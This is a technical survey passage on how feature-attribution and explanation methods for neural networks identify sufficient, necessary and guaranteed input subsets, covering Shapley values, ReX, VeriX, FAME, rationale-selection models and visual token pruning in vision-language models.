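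The theory of causation that Chockler and colleagues use handles such cases by letting a set of features be a cause. When the features don't affect one another, a set is a cause if masking all of it changes the answer but masking only part of it doesn't. *Unifying Formal Explanations* describes a related idea, the "contrastive reason", which identifies what must change to alter a prediction. In the beer example, "Tastes" is a cause by itself, while "good" and "refreshing" are a cause only together. A feature's responsibility, the score that ReX approximates, is 1/*k*, where *k* is the size of the smallest cause that includes the feature, so "Tastes" has a responsibility of 1 and the other two words have 1/2 each.

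"Tastes" is necessary because it belongs to both minimal subsets. If adding features never makes a sufficient subset insufficient, the necessary features are exactly those that all the minimal sufficient subsets share, so no single feature is necessary when two of these subsets have nothing in common. This rule can fail when some features count against the prediction. In the earlier text "The plot: slow, fun, superb", "fun" was necessary but not in the sufficient subset {"superb"}.

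Knowing which subsets suffice doesn't show which one the network relied on, because very different computations can have the same sufficient subsets. For example, three models could classify a two-word review, coded as before with 1 for praise, −1 for a complaint and 0 for a masked word. The first is the earlier model, which uses the second word only if the first is masked. The second takes the higher of the two values. The third adds them and answers "positive" if the sum is at least 1.

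| Input | First unmasked word | Higher value | Sum of at least 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | positive | positive | positive |
| (1, 0) | positive | positive | positive |
| (0, 1) | positive | positive | positive |
| (−1, 1) | not positive | positive | not positive |
| (1, −1) | positive | positive | not positive |

For the review (1, 1), masking shows that either word is sufficient and neither is necessary in all three models. But the first model relied on the first word, while the third relied on both. The second model compared the two words, which were equal, so the result gives no reason to pick one over the other. These differences appear only when a complaint replaces one of the words.

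"The subset that the network relies on" therefore has a definite meaning for the first model, but not for the other two. As noted earlier, real networks are closer to the third model, which adds up its evidence. If six parts of a cat are each sufficient, we can reasonably conclude that several of them contributed to the label and that the network could have done without most of them.

Some methods have to pick one subset anyway. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (Rathore and Tadepalli, 2025) turns sufficient subsets into rules about parts of an object, such as "head, wing and beak" for a bird, and looks for a short list of rules that together cover all the images of a class. In one photograph of a bee-eater, the paper found three sufficient subsets for ResNet50. The method assigns such a photograph to the first rule on the list that fits it, and the order of the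 list depends on how many other photographs each rule covers. The list therefore summarises which combinations of parts are enough across a class, but the rule assigned to a single photograph reveals little about how the network classified it. *ReasonX* (2026) notes the same ambiguity for decision trees, where one instance can also have several minimal subsets.

### Averaging over all subsets

Shapley values avoid choosing a subset by giving every feature a share of the prediction. They come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. For a model *m* and an instance *x* with *n* features, the value of feature *i* is

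*w*ᵢ = Σ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! × [*m*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *m*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over all subsets *S* of the other features. This is the same as restoring the masked features one at a time in every possible order and averaging how much the score changes when feature *i* returns.

Under the rule for "very good", "nice" and "good", the sentence "The movie was good, it was actually nice" scores 0.7. Only "nice" and "good" affect the score, so only the order in which they are added matters. "Nice" raises the score from 0 to 0.7 if it comes first and from 0.6 to 0.7 if it comes second, so its value is the average gain, (0.7 + 0.1)/2 = 0.4. "Good" adds 0.6 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its value is 0.3. The two values add up to the full score, but the only minimal sufficient subset is {"nice"}.

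For "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", which scores 0.9, Camburu and colleagues give Shapley values of 0.417 for "good", 0.367 for "nice" and 0.116 for "very". The minimal sufficient subset is {"very", "good"}, which leaves out "nice" even though its value is three times that of "very". "Very" has a low value because it raises the score only when "good" is already present, which happens in three of the six possible orders of adding the words, with gains of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. "Nice" has a high value because it would matter a lot if "good" were missing.

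Camburu argues that both answers are correct but describe different things. The minimal subset concerns the sentence as it stands, while Shapley values describe how the model behaves on the sentence and on all its partly masked versions. Either can leave out information that the other provides. For example, a model that always added 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good" would have the same Shapley values in the first sentence as the original model, but it would need both words to reach 0.7, whereas the original needs only "nice".

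Shapley values don't distinguish the three two-word models either. If a positive answer counts as 1 and any other as 0, each word has a value of 1/2 in all three models. Any method that uses only the outputs on masked versions of a review must give the same result for all three.

In other cases, the Shapley values do help to distinguish a subset that reflects the computation from one that masking created. The taste model links each opinion word to the nearest aspect of the beer. In "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing", the second "amazing" describes the smell. But masking "smell" and the first "amazing" leaves taste as the nearest aspect, so "Tastes" and the second "amazing" also form a minimal sufficient subset. The first "amazing" has a Shapley value of 0.42, and the second has only 0.08.

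Both approaches have trouble with evidence that cancels out. Camburu and colleagues describe a model that adds the scores for a beer's appearance, smell and taste and limits the total to between −1 and 1. For "The beer has an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste", it adds 1, 0.6 and −0.6 and returns 1. The words "amazing" and "appearance" are enough for that score, so the minimal subset leaves out "good smell" and "bad taste", even though the model used both.

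Masking one word at a time reveals only half of the cancellation. Without "good", the score falls to 0.4, so "good" is necessary. Without "bad", the total rises to 1.6, but the score is capped at 1 and doesn't change. "Bad" is therefore neither necessary nor part of the minimal subset, even though it subtracted 0.6 from the total. Its Shapley value of −0.23 shows that it counted against the score. But the value for "good" is 0.40, so the Shapley values alone don't reveal that the two words cancel exactly.

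## What do the remaining pixels and words still do?

A network usually needs far more of an image to reproduce its original confidence than to reproduce its answer. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, David Kelly and Hana Chockler measured both for three networks on three sets of photographs. On average, about 4% of the pixels were enough to keep the original class in first place. It took about 53% to form a set that was both sufficient and necessary for that class and also restored the original confidence.

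### Sufficient, complete and adjustment pixels

Kelly and Chockler use ReX's ranking of pixels by importance to edit two images. One starts blank and gains pixels in order of importance, while the other starts whole and loses the same pixels. These pixels are sufficient once the network assigns the first image the original class, and they are also necessary once it stops assigning that class to the second. Kelly and Chockler call a set that meets both conditions "complete". The user can also require the complete set to reach a chosen fraction of the original confidence.

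Confidence on the complete set can still differ from confidence on the full photograph. The adjustment pixels are those added to make the two match to four decimal places. The method adds the most important of the remaining pixels if confidence is too low, and the least important if it is too high.

One photograph shows a washbasin, which ResNet50 recognises with a confidence of 0.6.

| Pixels left in place | Confidence in "washbasin" |
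|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 0.60 |
| Sufficient pixels | 0.04 |
| Complete set | 0.757 |
| Complete set and adjustment pixels (82% of the photograph) | 0.60 |

Given only the sufficient pixels, the network ranks "washbasin" first, though with low confidence. Its confidence is higher on the complete set than on the whole photograph, so the remaining pixels lower its confidence. With the complete set masked, the network labels the remaining pixels "toilet seat".

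The adjustment pixels reduce the network's confidence in "washbasin" from 0.757 to 0.6, yet the network labels them "washbasin" when given them alone. If every pixel added a fixed amount to the score of each class, pixels that favour "washbasin" by themselves would not normally make it less likely, so their effect must depend on what else is visible.

The average of 53% is an upper limit, because the search adds pixels in a fixed order and a smaller set might match the original confidence. Requiring a match to four decimal places probably raises the average too. The choice of ranking matters less. The average was 54% with LIME's ranking and 59% with the ranking from Grad-CAM, another explanation method, even though preserving the class took 14% of the image with LIME's ranking and 4% with ReX's. The amount needed to match the confidence varied greatly between photographs, with a standard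 deviation of about 28% of the image for ReX.

The figure also doesn't mean that the network ignored the other 47%, since their effects could cancel out, like those of "good smell" and "bad taste" in the beer review.

The network's prediction after the complete set is masked gives some idea of what the other pixels contain. Kelly and Chockler found that this prediction was usually fairly close to the original in ImageNet's hierarchy of classes. For a photograph of a colobus monkey, ResNet50 predicted "guenon", another kind of monkey. It had identified the species from the complete set, which included the muzzle, and the remaining pixels were still enough to identify a monkey. Among the exceptions was a photograph that MobileNet, a smaller network, wrongly labelled "ox" and then labelled "moped" from the remaining pixels.

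### Adding pixels can change the answer

Adding pixels from the same photograph can also change the network's answer. ResNet50 recognised a ladybug with a confidence of 0.46, and ReX found a small set of pixels that was enough for the network to give that answer. When Kelly and Chockler added a few more, the answer became "eft", a young newt. They give the number of added pixels as 10 in one place and 20 in another. With all the pixels restored, the answer was "ladybug" again.

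Here, a classifier is monotonic if adding more of an image to a sufficient subset never changes the class. The ladybug image shows that ResNet50 is not monotonic. ReX stops as soon as the original class takes first place, so the lead over the next class may be tiny, and adding a few unfavourable pixels can reverse it. A subset that had to reach a confidence of 0.9 would be harder to overturn.

In a monotonic classifier, every sufficient subset shares at least one pixel with every necessary subset, because masking pixels outside a sufficient subset can't change the answer. Without monotonicity, the two subsets can be separate, as "superb" and "fun" were in the five-word review.

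A subset is "super sufficient" if the network predicts the same class whatever other pixels from the image are added to it. Requiring this would rule out the ladybug subset. But if 48,000 pixels lie outside a subset, there are 2^48,000 combinations to check, and even checking them all would not test pixel values other than the original and blank.

### Small changes spread over many pixels

Someone can also change the remaining pixels slightly instead of removing them. An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network gives a different answer. This can work even when the altered pixels originally contributed nothing to the prediction, for example in a linear classifier.

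Suppose an image has 50,000 pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A classifier multiplies each brightness by a weight, adds the results to get a total *z*, and answers "dog" if *z* is above 0. A white dog covers 2,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.001, so the dog contributes 2. The other 48,000 pixels are a grey background with a brightness of 0.5. Half of them have a weight of 0.001 and half −0.001, so the background contributes 0.

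Masking the background with black leaves *z* at 2 and the confidence at its original 0.88. Masking the dog lowers *z* to 0, and the answer is no longer "dog". The dog's pixels are therefore both sufficient and necessary for that answer.

Now change every background pixel by 0.05, about 13 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Darken the pixels with positive weights and brighten those with negative weights. The total falls by

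48,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 2.4,

so *z* is now −0.4 and the classifier no longer answers "dog", although the dog itself hasn't changed. The same change to the dog's pixels would lower *z* by only 0.1, because there are so few of them.

In general, if each pixel can change by up to *ε*, the total can fall by *ε* Σ|*w*ⱼ|, where *w*ⱼ is the weight of pixel *j*. Positive and negative weights cancelled in the original image, but here their absolute values add up. If every background pixel instead moved up or down by 0.05 at random, *z* would typically change by only about 0.01. Random background noise therefore has almost no effect on the classifier, but changes chosen according to the signs of its weights can reverse the answer.

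### Guarantees within a stated range

To rule out such changes, a subset must guarantee the prediction. Research based on formal logic calls a guaranteed sufficient subset an abductive explanation. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, define it relative to a range of permitted inputs. If each pixel can change by at most *ε*, a set *S* qualifies when

*m*(*x′*) = *m*(*x*) for every *x′* that agrees with *x* on *S* and differs from it by at most *ε* at every other pixel.

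*S* can be empty if no adversarial example exists within the range, but if one exists, *S* must include at least one of the pixels it changes. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) formalizes this connection and shows that an adversarial example within distance *ε* always implies a contrastive explanation (a minimal group of pixels whose changes can alter the prediction) within the same distance.

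A guarantee over a wide range also covers every narrower one, so the smallest guaranteed subset never shrinks as *ε* grows. The table shows how many of the 50,000 pixels must stay fixed for the linear classifier.

| Change allowed at each free pixel | Pixels that must stay fixed |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 10,001 |
| 0.1 | 30,001 |
| 0.2 | 40,001 |
| Any brightness from 0 to 1 | 46,001 |

When the other pixels can change by at most 0.05, fixing any 10,001 pixels guarantees the prediction, because all the weights have the same size. The fixed pixels could all be background, with every pixel of the dog free to change. That set would be useless in a masking test because it contains none of the evidence for a dog. The guarantee doesn't cover masking, since turning a white pixel black changes it by 1, twenty times the permitted amount. A guarantee against small changes therefore identifies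 pixels the prediction is sensitive to, which need not be the pixels that support it.

### Remove and verify

*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) uses a verifier to find a guaranteed subset, starting with the whole image fixed and freeing one feature at a time. The paper illustrates the procedure with nine features.

The verifier first lets feature 1 vary within the range and proves that the prediction can't change. It then proves the same for 1 and 2 together, and for 1, 2 and 3. When feature 4 can vary as well, it finds a combination of values that changes the prediction, so 4 has to stay fixed. It tests the remaining features in turn and finds that 6, 7 and 9 can also vary, but 5 and 8 have to stay fixed, which leaves {4, 5, 8}.

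One pass is enough because freeing more features only makes the guarantee harder to satisfy, so a feature that could not be freed early in the pass could not be freed at the end either. For the same reason, no group of features can be removed from the final set, whereas SIS rules out only the removal of a single feature.

For each test, the verifier has to consider infinitely many inputs. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes how current verifiers do this for networks built from ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Once the verifier assumes which units are active, the network is linear and the worst-case output is easy to compute. The verifier tries different assumptions and calculates bounds on the possible outputs, which often rule out many combinations at once. Still, the number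 of combinations it has to check can double with every unit. Elsaleh and colleagues save the combinations that a verifier has ruled out and reuse them in related tests, which made verification up to 1.9 times as fast.

Each fixed feature comes with a counterexample, an input showing how changing that feature can alter the prediction. In VeriX's handwritten-digit results, many of the fixed pixels lay in the black background. For a handwritten "1", some of them ruled out "8" and others ruled out "5" or "2". The absence of a stroke in those places is part of the evidence, because a white stroke there would have made a different digit.

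### How large the guaranteed subsets are

The order in which the search frees pixels affects how many stay fixed. VeriX starts with the pixels that affect the confidence least when changed individually. On the digits, this left 181 pixels fixed on average, compared with 294 for a random order. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) introduces a successor, VeriX+, which obtains still smaller sets by basing the order on bounds for the chosen range.

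FAME avoids a fixed order by freeing many pixels at once. Two pixels may each be harmless alone but change the prediction together, so testing each pixel separately isn't enough. FAME instead finds a linear function that bounds how far any other class could gain on the predicted one. It adds up the worst contribution of each pixel in a batch, as in the dog example, and frees the batch only if the sum can't change the prediction. Freeing some pixels lets it calculate tighter bounds for the rest, so it can repeat the process and free more.

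The table compares the methods on images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels, and images of traffic signs, which measure 32 by 32 pixels. The allowed change is given as a share of the full brightness range.

| Method | Images and type of network | Allowed change | Average set | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX | Digits, fully connected | 5% | 181 | 175 s |
| VeriX | Signs, convolutional | 0.5% | 357 | 854 s |
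| VeriX+ | Digits, convolutional | 5% | 160 | 57 s |
| FAME, then VeriX+ | Digits, convolutional | 5% | 114 | 34 s |
| VeriX+ | Signs, convolutional | 1% | 338 | 185 s |
| FAME | Signs, convolutional | 1% | 322 | 7 s |

The times for VeriX come from a different computer and different networks, so only the comparisons between VeriX+ and FAME are direct. Those comparisons leave out images whose prediction no permitted change could alter, for which the set would be empty. All the networks are small. For example, the convolutional network for digits in the FAME experiments has two convolutional layers followed by one hidden layer of 20 units.

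Between a seventh and a quarter of a digit's pixels must be held fixed to guarantee that its class stays the same when the other pixels change by up to 5%. Wider ranges require fixing more pixels. For one handwritten "0", Wu and colleagues narrowed the range step by step from 100% to 5% and found that they could free more and more pixels. At 1%, they didn't need to fix any.

Boumazouza and colleagues also applied FAME to a small residual network trained on CIFAR-10, where exact verification consistently ran out of time or memory. The allowed change was 2 of the 255 brightness steps. A single round freed only about 5 of the 1,024 pixels. Repeated rounds freed 476 on average and took about 32 minutes per image on a data-centre graphics processor. The full procedure adds a step that should only free more pixels, but the paper reports a lower average of 241 for it, perhaps because that average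 covers a different set of images. These two averages leave 54% and 76% of the pixels fixed. Much of this may be due to loose bounds, since FAME keeps any pixel it can't prove harmless.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2025) speeds up the proofs by merging units that behave similarly. The smaller network returns a range of possible scores for each class. If the lowest score for the predicted class is at least as high as the highest score for every other class, the guarantee also holds for the original network. If the ranges overlap, the test is inconclusive and the method splits some of the merged units. The method reduced the average time per image from 208 to 122 seconds for digits, from 31 to 20 minutes for CIFAR-10 and from 6.5 to 2.8 hours for traffic signs.

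The same paper tested how often subsets from SIS and Anchors came with a guarantee. It allowed only changes within a fixed distance of the original image.

| Method | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIS | 22% | 0% | 6% |
| Anchors | 25% | 3% | 17% |

SIS subsets are constructed to pass the masking test, so these results show that passing it establishes little about what the network predicts when the masked pixels take other values. Anchors varies the rest of the image, but checks only a sample of the possible variations. Wu and colleagues placed the pixels selected by Anchors on top of other images from the same dataset. For digits, 85 of 100 selections preserved the prediction on every image when tested across 10 images, but only 37 did when tested across 1,000. For traffic signs, the number fell from 72 to 15.

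### Why the smallest set is so hard to find

Remove-and-verify finds a set that can't be reduced, but removing features in a different order might have led to a smaller one. Finding the smallest set requires answering questions of the form "Is there a set of at most *B* features that keeps the prediction the same for all permitted values of the other features?"

In an NP problem, a proposed solution may be hard to find but is easy to check. Here, even checking a proposed subset is NP-hard, since a verifier must rule out every permitted change. Finding the smallest guaranteed subset is Σ₂ᴾ-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem in Σ₂ᴾ, a class that includes problems of the form "there is a choice such that, for all responses, something holds". Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that, under standard assumptions, this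 search can take exponentially many runs of the verifier.

The difficulty comes from interactions between features. A neural additive model processes each feature with a separate small network and adds up the outputs, so each feature has its own worst-case effect on the total. Suppose the total is 4, the prediction changes if it falls below 0, and the five features can lower it by 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. Letting the first three vary lowers the total by at most 3, but letting any four vary could lower it by at least 5. The smallest subset that guarantees the prediction when held fixed therefore has two features.

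In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) use this property to find the smallest set exactly. They rank the features by their worst-case effects, then search for the point where freeing one more would break the guarantee. The number of verifier runs in this search grows only logarithmically with the number of features.

Refaeli and colleagues prove that the problem becomes Σ₂ᴾ-hard again if the model also contains terms that depend on small groups of features, even when group size is bounded by a constant. One of their examples shows why adding up worst cases no longer works. A feature appears in two terms, which are −2 and 3 at its original value and 3 and −2 at its other value. The total is 1 either way, so the feature can safely vary. But each term has a worst case of −2, and adding these gives −4, which would be wrongly read as a sign that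 the prediction could change. An exact method has to account for such dependencies, which in a general network can involve any combination of features.

### Replacing words outside the rationale

Words can't change by 5% as pixels can, so a guarantee for text has to state which replacements are allowed. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021) defines these in two ways. One allows any point within a distance *ε* of the word's vector, including points that correspond to no actual word. The other allows the *k* words with the closest vectors. The guaranteed subset grows as *ε* or *k* increases. For some values of *ε*, the search ran out of time even though the networks had at most 18,000 parameters.

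In the five-word review "The plot: slow, fun, superb", the word "superb" is enough for a positive label when the others are masked. But suppose each of the other four words can be replaced by any word that scores −1 or more. If all four replacements score −1, the total falls from 4 to −1 and the confidence in "positive" from 0.98 to 0.27. Keeping "fun" as well as "superb" holds the total at 2 or above, so those two words together guarantee a positive label.

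A changed label may be correct, because a review that now contains four complaints may be negative. A replacement should count as an adversarial example only if a reader would still judge the sentiment to be the same. Choosing replacements with similar word vectors doesn't ensure this, because opposites such as "good" and "bad" appear in similar contexts and so often have similar vectors. A guaranteed subset may therefore have to include a word only because one of its permitted replacements would change what the review means.

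Small effects can add up across a long review, as they do across an image. If 200 neutral words each had a replacement that lowered the total by 0.05, replacing all of them would lower it by 10, more than three times what "superb" contributes. But a reader would notice 200 new words, whereas a change of 0.05 in the brightness of 48,000 pixels can be hard to see. An inconspicuous attack on a review therefore needs a few replacements with large effects, so the number of words that may change matters as much as the list of substitutes for each word.

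## Can a network that reads only part of its input do as well?

A designer can also build a system in which a selector chooses some of the words and a predictor computes the answer from those words alone. This design seems to guarantee that the prediction depends on only part of the input, so the main thing left to measure is how much accuracy the system loses.

### Selecting words from reviews

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built an influential early system of this kind for beer reviews. Their selector processes the whole review in both directions and gives each word a probability of selection. It then chooses words at random according to these probabilities, and the predictor estimates the reviewer's rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the chosen words. Training minimises the expected value of

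(*ŷ* − *y*)² + *λ*₁ Σ *z*ₜ + *λ*₂ Σ |*z*ₜ − *z*ₜ₋₁|,

where *ŷ* is the predicted rating, *y* is the true one, and *z*ₜ is 1 if the selector keeps word *t* and 0 if it doesn't. The *λ*₁ term is a charge for each word kept. The *λ*₂ term is a charge for each switch between keeping and dropping words, which favours phrases over scattered words.

When Lei and colleagues tested word selection for single aspects of a beer, they set *λ*₂ to twice *λ*₁. The penalty for a four-word phrase from the middle of a review is then 8*λ*₁, half for the words and half for the two switches at its ends. Four isolated words have a penalty of 20*λ*₁, because they involve eight switches.

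With the full text, their best network had a mean squared error of 0.0087, which corresponds to about half a star on the reviewers' five-star scale. They then varied the penalties to change how much of the text the selector kept. They report that the error was close to the full-text level even when the selector kept few words. For single aspects, they measured how many of the selected words came from sentences that people had marked as about that aspect.

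| Aspect | Words kept | Kept words from the marked sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 14% | 96.3% |
| Smell | 7% | 95.1% |
| Palate | 7% | 80.2% |

The reviews average 145 words, so 7% is about ten words. The last column shows whether the selected words were about the right aspect, but not how accurately they predicted the rating. The training data also helped. Ratings for different aspects of a beer tend to rise and fall together, so Lei and colleagues trained on reviews in which this correlation was weaker, which made praise for the taste less useful for predicting the smell rating.

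Reading less can even improve the result. In a second experiment, systems had to find similar questions on a technical forum. On a scale where 100 is a perfect ranking, a system that used the full body of each question scored 53.0, while one that selected about 12% of the question's words scored 54.6. A system that used only the title, about 10% of the text, scored 60.0. The body often contains irrelevant details, which can make two similar questions look different.

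### Training the parts separately

The random choices make this design difficult to train. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, ran it from five random starting points on SST, the dataset of short film-review sentences, and its scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.84. Their alternative, FRESH, trains the parts one after another:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the full texts.
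2. Use its attention weights or gradients to score the words of each text, and keep either the highest-scoring words or the highest-scoring continuous passage.
3. Train a new classifier that receives only these excerpts.

The table compares FRESH with the same kind of classifier trained on full texts. The scores are F1 averaged over the classes, and the last two columns give the best version of each method.

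| Task | Average length | Share kept | Full text | FRESH | Lei and colleagues' design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of sentences (SST) | 17 words | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 728 words | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Topics of news articles | 30 words | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Results of medical trials | 349 words | 10% | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Answers about a passage | 297 words | 20% | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

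FRESH lost only one point on film reviews, where it kept more than 200 words. On SST, where it kept three or four words, it lost nine points, probably because so few words often can't include both an opinion and the negation or contrast that changes its meaning.

People could also identify the sentiment of film reviews from excerpts. They were right for 92% of 100 reviews when they read passages chosen by FRESH, and for 84% when they read random passages of the same length. When the excerpts were made of separate words instead, they were right for 87% with FRESH's choices and 65% with random ones. Long reviews evidently repeat their verdict often enough that people can usually identify it from a random third of the text, provided that third is continuous.

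In an example from *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025), a model is more confident that the excerpt "the greatest family-oriented" is positive than that the full sentence is, because the other words push the prediction away from positive. But good sufficiency scores did not predict whether rationales would improve classification.

### What the selector has already read

The predictor receives only the excerpt, but the system as a whole uses more of the text. In FRESH, the classifier that scores the words reads the complete text, and its internal representation of each word may carry information from all the others. The words chosen for the excerpt can therefore depend on words the predictor never receives.

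Camburu gives the example of a simple sentiment model. If a text contains "very good", the selector passes on only "very" and the predictor returns 1. If it contains "not good", the selector passes on only "not" and the predictor returns −0.8. If it contains "good" without "very" or "not" in front, the selector passes on "good" and the predictor returns 0.8. For any other text, the selector passes on nothing and the predictor returns 0.

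For "The movie is very good", the selector passes only "very" to the predictor, but it would not have selected "very" without "good" in the sentence. This is a form of the label encoding described earlier. Camburu checks the selection by running the whole system again on the selected words alone. Given just "very", the selector passes on nothing and the score falls from 1 to 0, so "very" is not a sufficient subset for the system.

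*Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) describes another approach, a 2019 method that adds a third network to predict the label from the words left out. Training rewards the selector when this network fails. This requirement is much stricter than sufficiency. In the earlier review with eight favourable phrases, three are enough for a confidence of 0.9, but the selector would have to take all eight to leave no evidence of the label in the remaining words.

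### Training for small sufficient subsets

A single network can also learn both to make a prediction and to mark a subset of features sufficient for that prediction. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, trained networks that output a prediction and a number from 0 to 1 for each feature. Features with a number of at least 0.5 form the subset. The network then processes the input again with the other features replaced, and training penalises it for changing its prediction and for marking many features.

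The researchers replaced the other features with a fixed baseline, random values, or the most damaging values an automated attack could find within 0.12 of the originals. In the table, "agreement" is the share of test inputs whose prediction stayed the same after the replacement.

| Data | Replacement | Subset size | Agreement | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Zeros | 23.7% | 96.5% | −1.3 points |
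| Handwritten digits | Random values | 0.65% | 99.1% | +0.4 |
| Handwritten digits | Attack | 1.4% | 99.3% | +0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Attack | 13.0% | 90.4% | −2.0 |
| ImageNet | Attack | 0.46% | 80.9% | −4.7 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | Blank marker | 29.0% | 98.1% | −0.9 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | Random words | 49.7% | 95.7% | −0.9 |

The accuracy column measures the network's ordinary predictions, which still use the full input. The agreement column limits how much accuracy the network can lose when it uses only part of the input. With 29% of the words, the network gave its original answer for 98.1% of film reviews, so its accuracy on the reduced reviews can be at most about two points below its accuracy on full ones. The extra training lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, so the total loss compared with an ordinary classifier is less than three points.

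The special training did not make the subsets of words selected from film reviews smaller. Backward selection on an ordinary network kept 22.6% of the words and preserved the network's answer for 97.9% of the reviews. The advantage of the special training was speed, as it cut the time needed to select the words from 15 seconds per review to about a thousandth of a second.

The subset for ImageNet was about 230 pixels of a 224 by 224 photograph, but the attack could change the other pixels only slightly. The network therefore still received a recognisable photograph, and its answer changed for almost one image in five, so the result does not mean that the network can classify from 230 pixels. For digits, about five pixels were enough when the others had random values, but 186 were needed when the others were zero. Since the network learns from its own selections, it may also have learned to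 encode the digit in which pixels it selects.

The 49.7% for film reviews may result partly from the method. Bassan and colleagues note that when the penalty on subset size is close to zero, the subsets settle at about half the input, because the random starting values put about half the features above the 0.5 threshold. Such a subset could be a largely arbitrary half of the review that happens to be enough.

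### Dropping parts of an image

Vision-language models can save time and memory by processing less of an image. An image encoder, usually a vision transformer, turns the image into visual tokens that each correspond to a small area. A language model then processes these tokens together with the words of the question. *ERASE* (Lee, Min and Kim, 2026) reports that a 2K image produces about 3,000 tokens and a 4K image about 16,000. Pruning methods reduce the processing by dropping many of these tokens.

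Some methods choose tokens from the image alone, some use the question, and some combine the two. ERASE first drops tokens whose patches have no detected edge and at most average variety in brightness, such as patches of clear sky. Inside the language model, it then ranks the remaining tokens by how much attention they receive from the question's words. It does this at layer 2, where the ranking also uses edges and brightness, and again about two thirds of the way through the model.

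How well attention identifies the important regions of an image depends on the layer. Kang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *When Text Matters*, divided images into eight regions, masked the tokens of one region at a time, and measured how much this increased the model's error on the correct answer. In the early layers, attention from the question's words predicted poorly which regions mattered, and it differed little between two questions about the same image. It predicted them much better in the middle layers.

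Their method therefore prunes tokens twice. Before the language model, it ranks the tokens by the attention they received in the image encoder and keeps more than the target number. Halfway through the language model, it makes the final choice by the attention the tokens receive from the question. For an image with 1,000 tokens and a target of 200, the first half of the layers processes 360 tokens and the second half 200. With 80% of the tokens dropped, three models kept 92.8% of their full performance on average. With the same amount of computation, making the final choice a quarter of the way through lowered this to 84.9%, and making it three quarters of the way through lowered it to 90.7%.

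The table shows the scores of one of these models, Qwen3-VL-8B, on five of the eight tasks.

| Task | All tokens | 30% kept | 20% kept | 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing photographs (NoCaps) | 63.5 | 63.8 | 63.5 | 62.9 |
| Diagrams (AI2D) | 83.7 | 82.7 | 82.0 | 79.9 |
| Text in photographs (TextVQA) | 83.0 | 81.5 | 80.5 | 76.9 |
| Charts (ChartQA) | 83.5 | 78.2 | 75.2 | 69.1 |
| Infographics (InfoVQA) | 81.2 | 70.2 | 64.6 | 56.8 |

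Describing a photograph needed very few tokens, but the score for infographics fell by 24 points. An infographic contains many small pieces of text, and the answer may be in any of them or require combining several. Scores also depend heavily on how well the method chooses tokens. With 10% of the tokens, an older method called FastV scored 19.4 on charts, while Kang and colleagues' method scored 69.1.

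Other recent studies report similar losses. *Object-Centric Vision Token Pruning for Vision Language Models* (2025) tested LLaVA-1.5, an older model with 576 tokens per image, and kept 97.7% of its accuracy with 22% of the tokens and 95.5% with 11%. *VPRune* (2026) kept 99.5% of full performance with 80% of the tokens, 98.1% with 60% and 94.9% with 30%. Its advantage over other methods was largest for text in photographs and for charts, where heavy pruning is most likely to remove something essential. *METEOR* (2025) adjusts the number of tokens to each image and question, and kept more for reading text than for general questions about diagrams.

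The loss of accuracy also depends on the model. When Lee and colleagues' method kept an average of 25% of the tokens per layer, Qwen2.5-VL-7B retained 95.7% of its accuracy, InternVL3-8B retained 91.9% and Qwen3-VL-8B retained 86.7%.

### Information that has already spread

These percentages refer to tokens, which can contain information from the whole image, like the tokens that DD-CAM masks. Each attention layer in a transformer updates a token with a weighted average of information from other tokens. ERASE passes the complete image through the encoder before it drops any tokens, so the ones it keeps may already contain information from the ones it removes.

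In an extreme case, one token can be enough for a task that depends on every pixel. Suppose a network reads a 784-pixel black-and-white digit with one token per pixel, and its first layer gives every token the average of all the pixels. Each token then contains enough information to work out how many pixels are on. If a method dropped 783 tokens after that layer, the later layers could still work out whether that number is odd or even, although changing any pixel would reverse the answer.

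The later a method drops a token, the more layers could have copied information from it. In Kang and colleagues' method, the tokens dropped at the midpoint of Qwen3-VL-8B have already passed through the image encoder and 18 layers of the language model. The results therefore show how much the later layers can do without, which is useful for saving computation but provides little evidence about how many pixels the model needs. Removing patches before the first layer, as in the random removal tests described earlier, is a stricter test.

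### Looking at a few regions in turn

A system can avoid processing most of an image's fine detail. *Emulating Human-like Adaptive Vision for Efficient and Flexible Machine Visual Perception* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes AdaptiveNN, which starts with a low-resolution view of the whole image. One part of the system then proposes a small square region to examine, and another estimates how much further examination would improve the result. If the expected improvement exceeds a threshold, the system processes the region in detail, combines the new information with what it has already gathered, and repeats the procedure. Otherwise it gives its answer.

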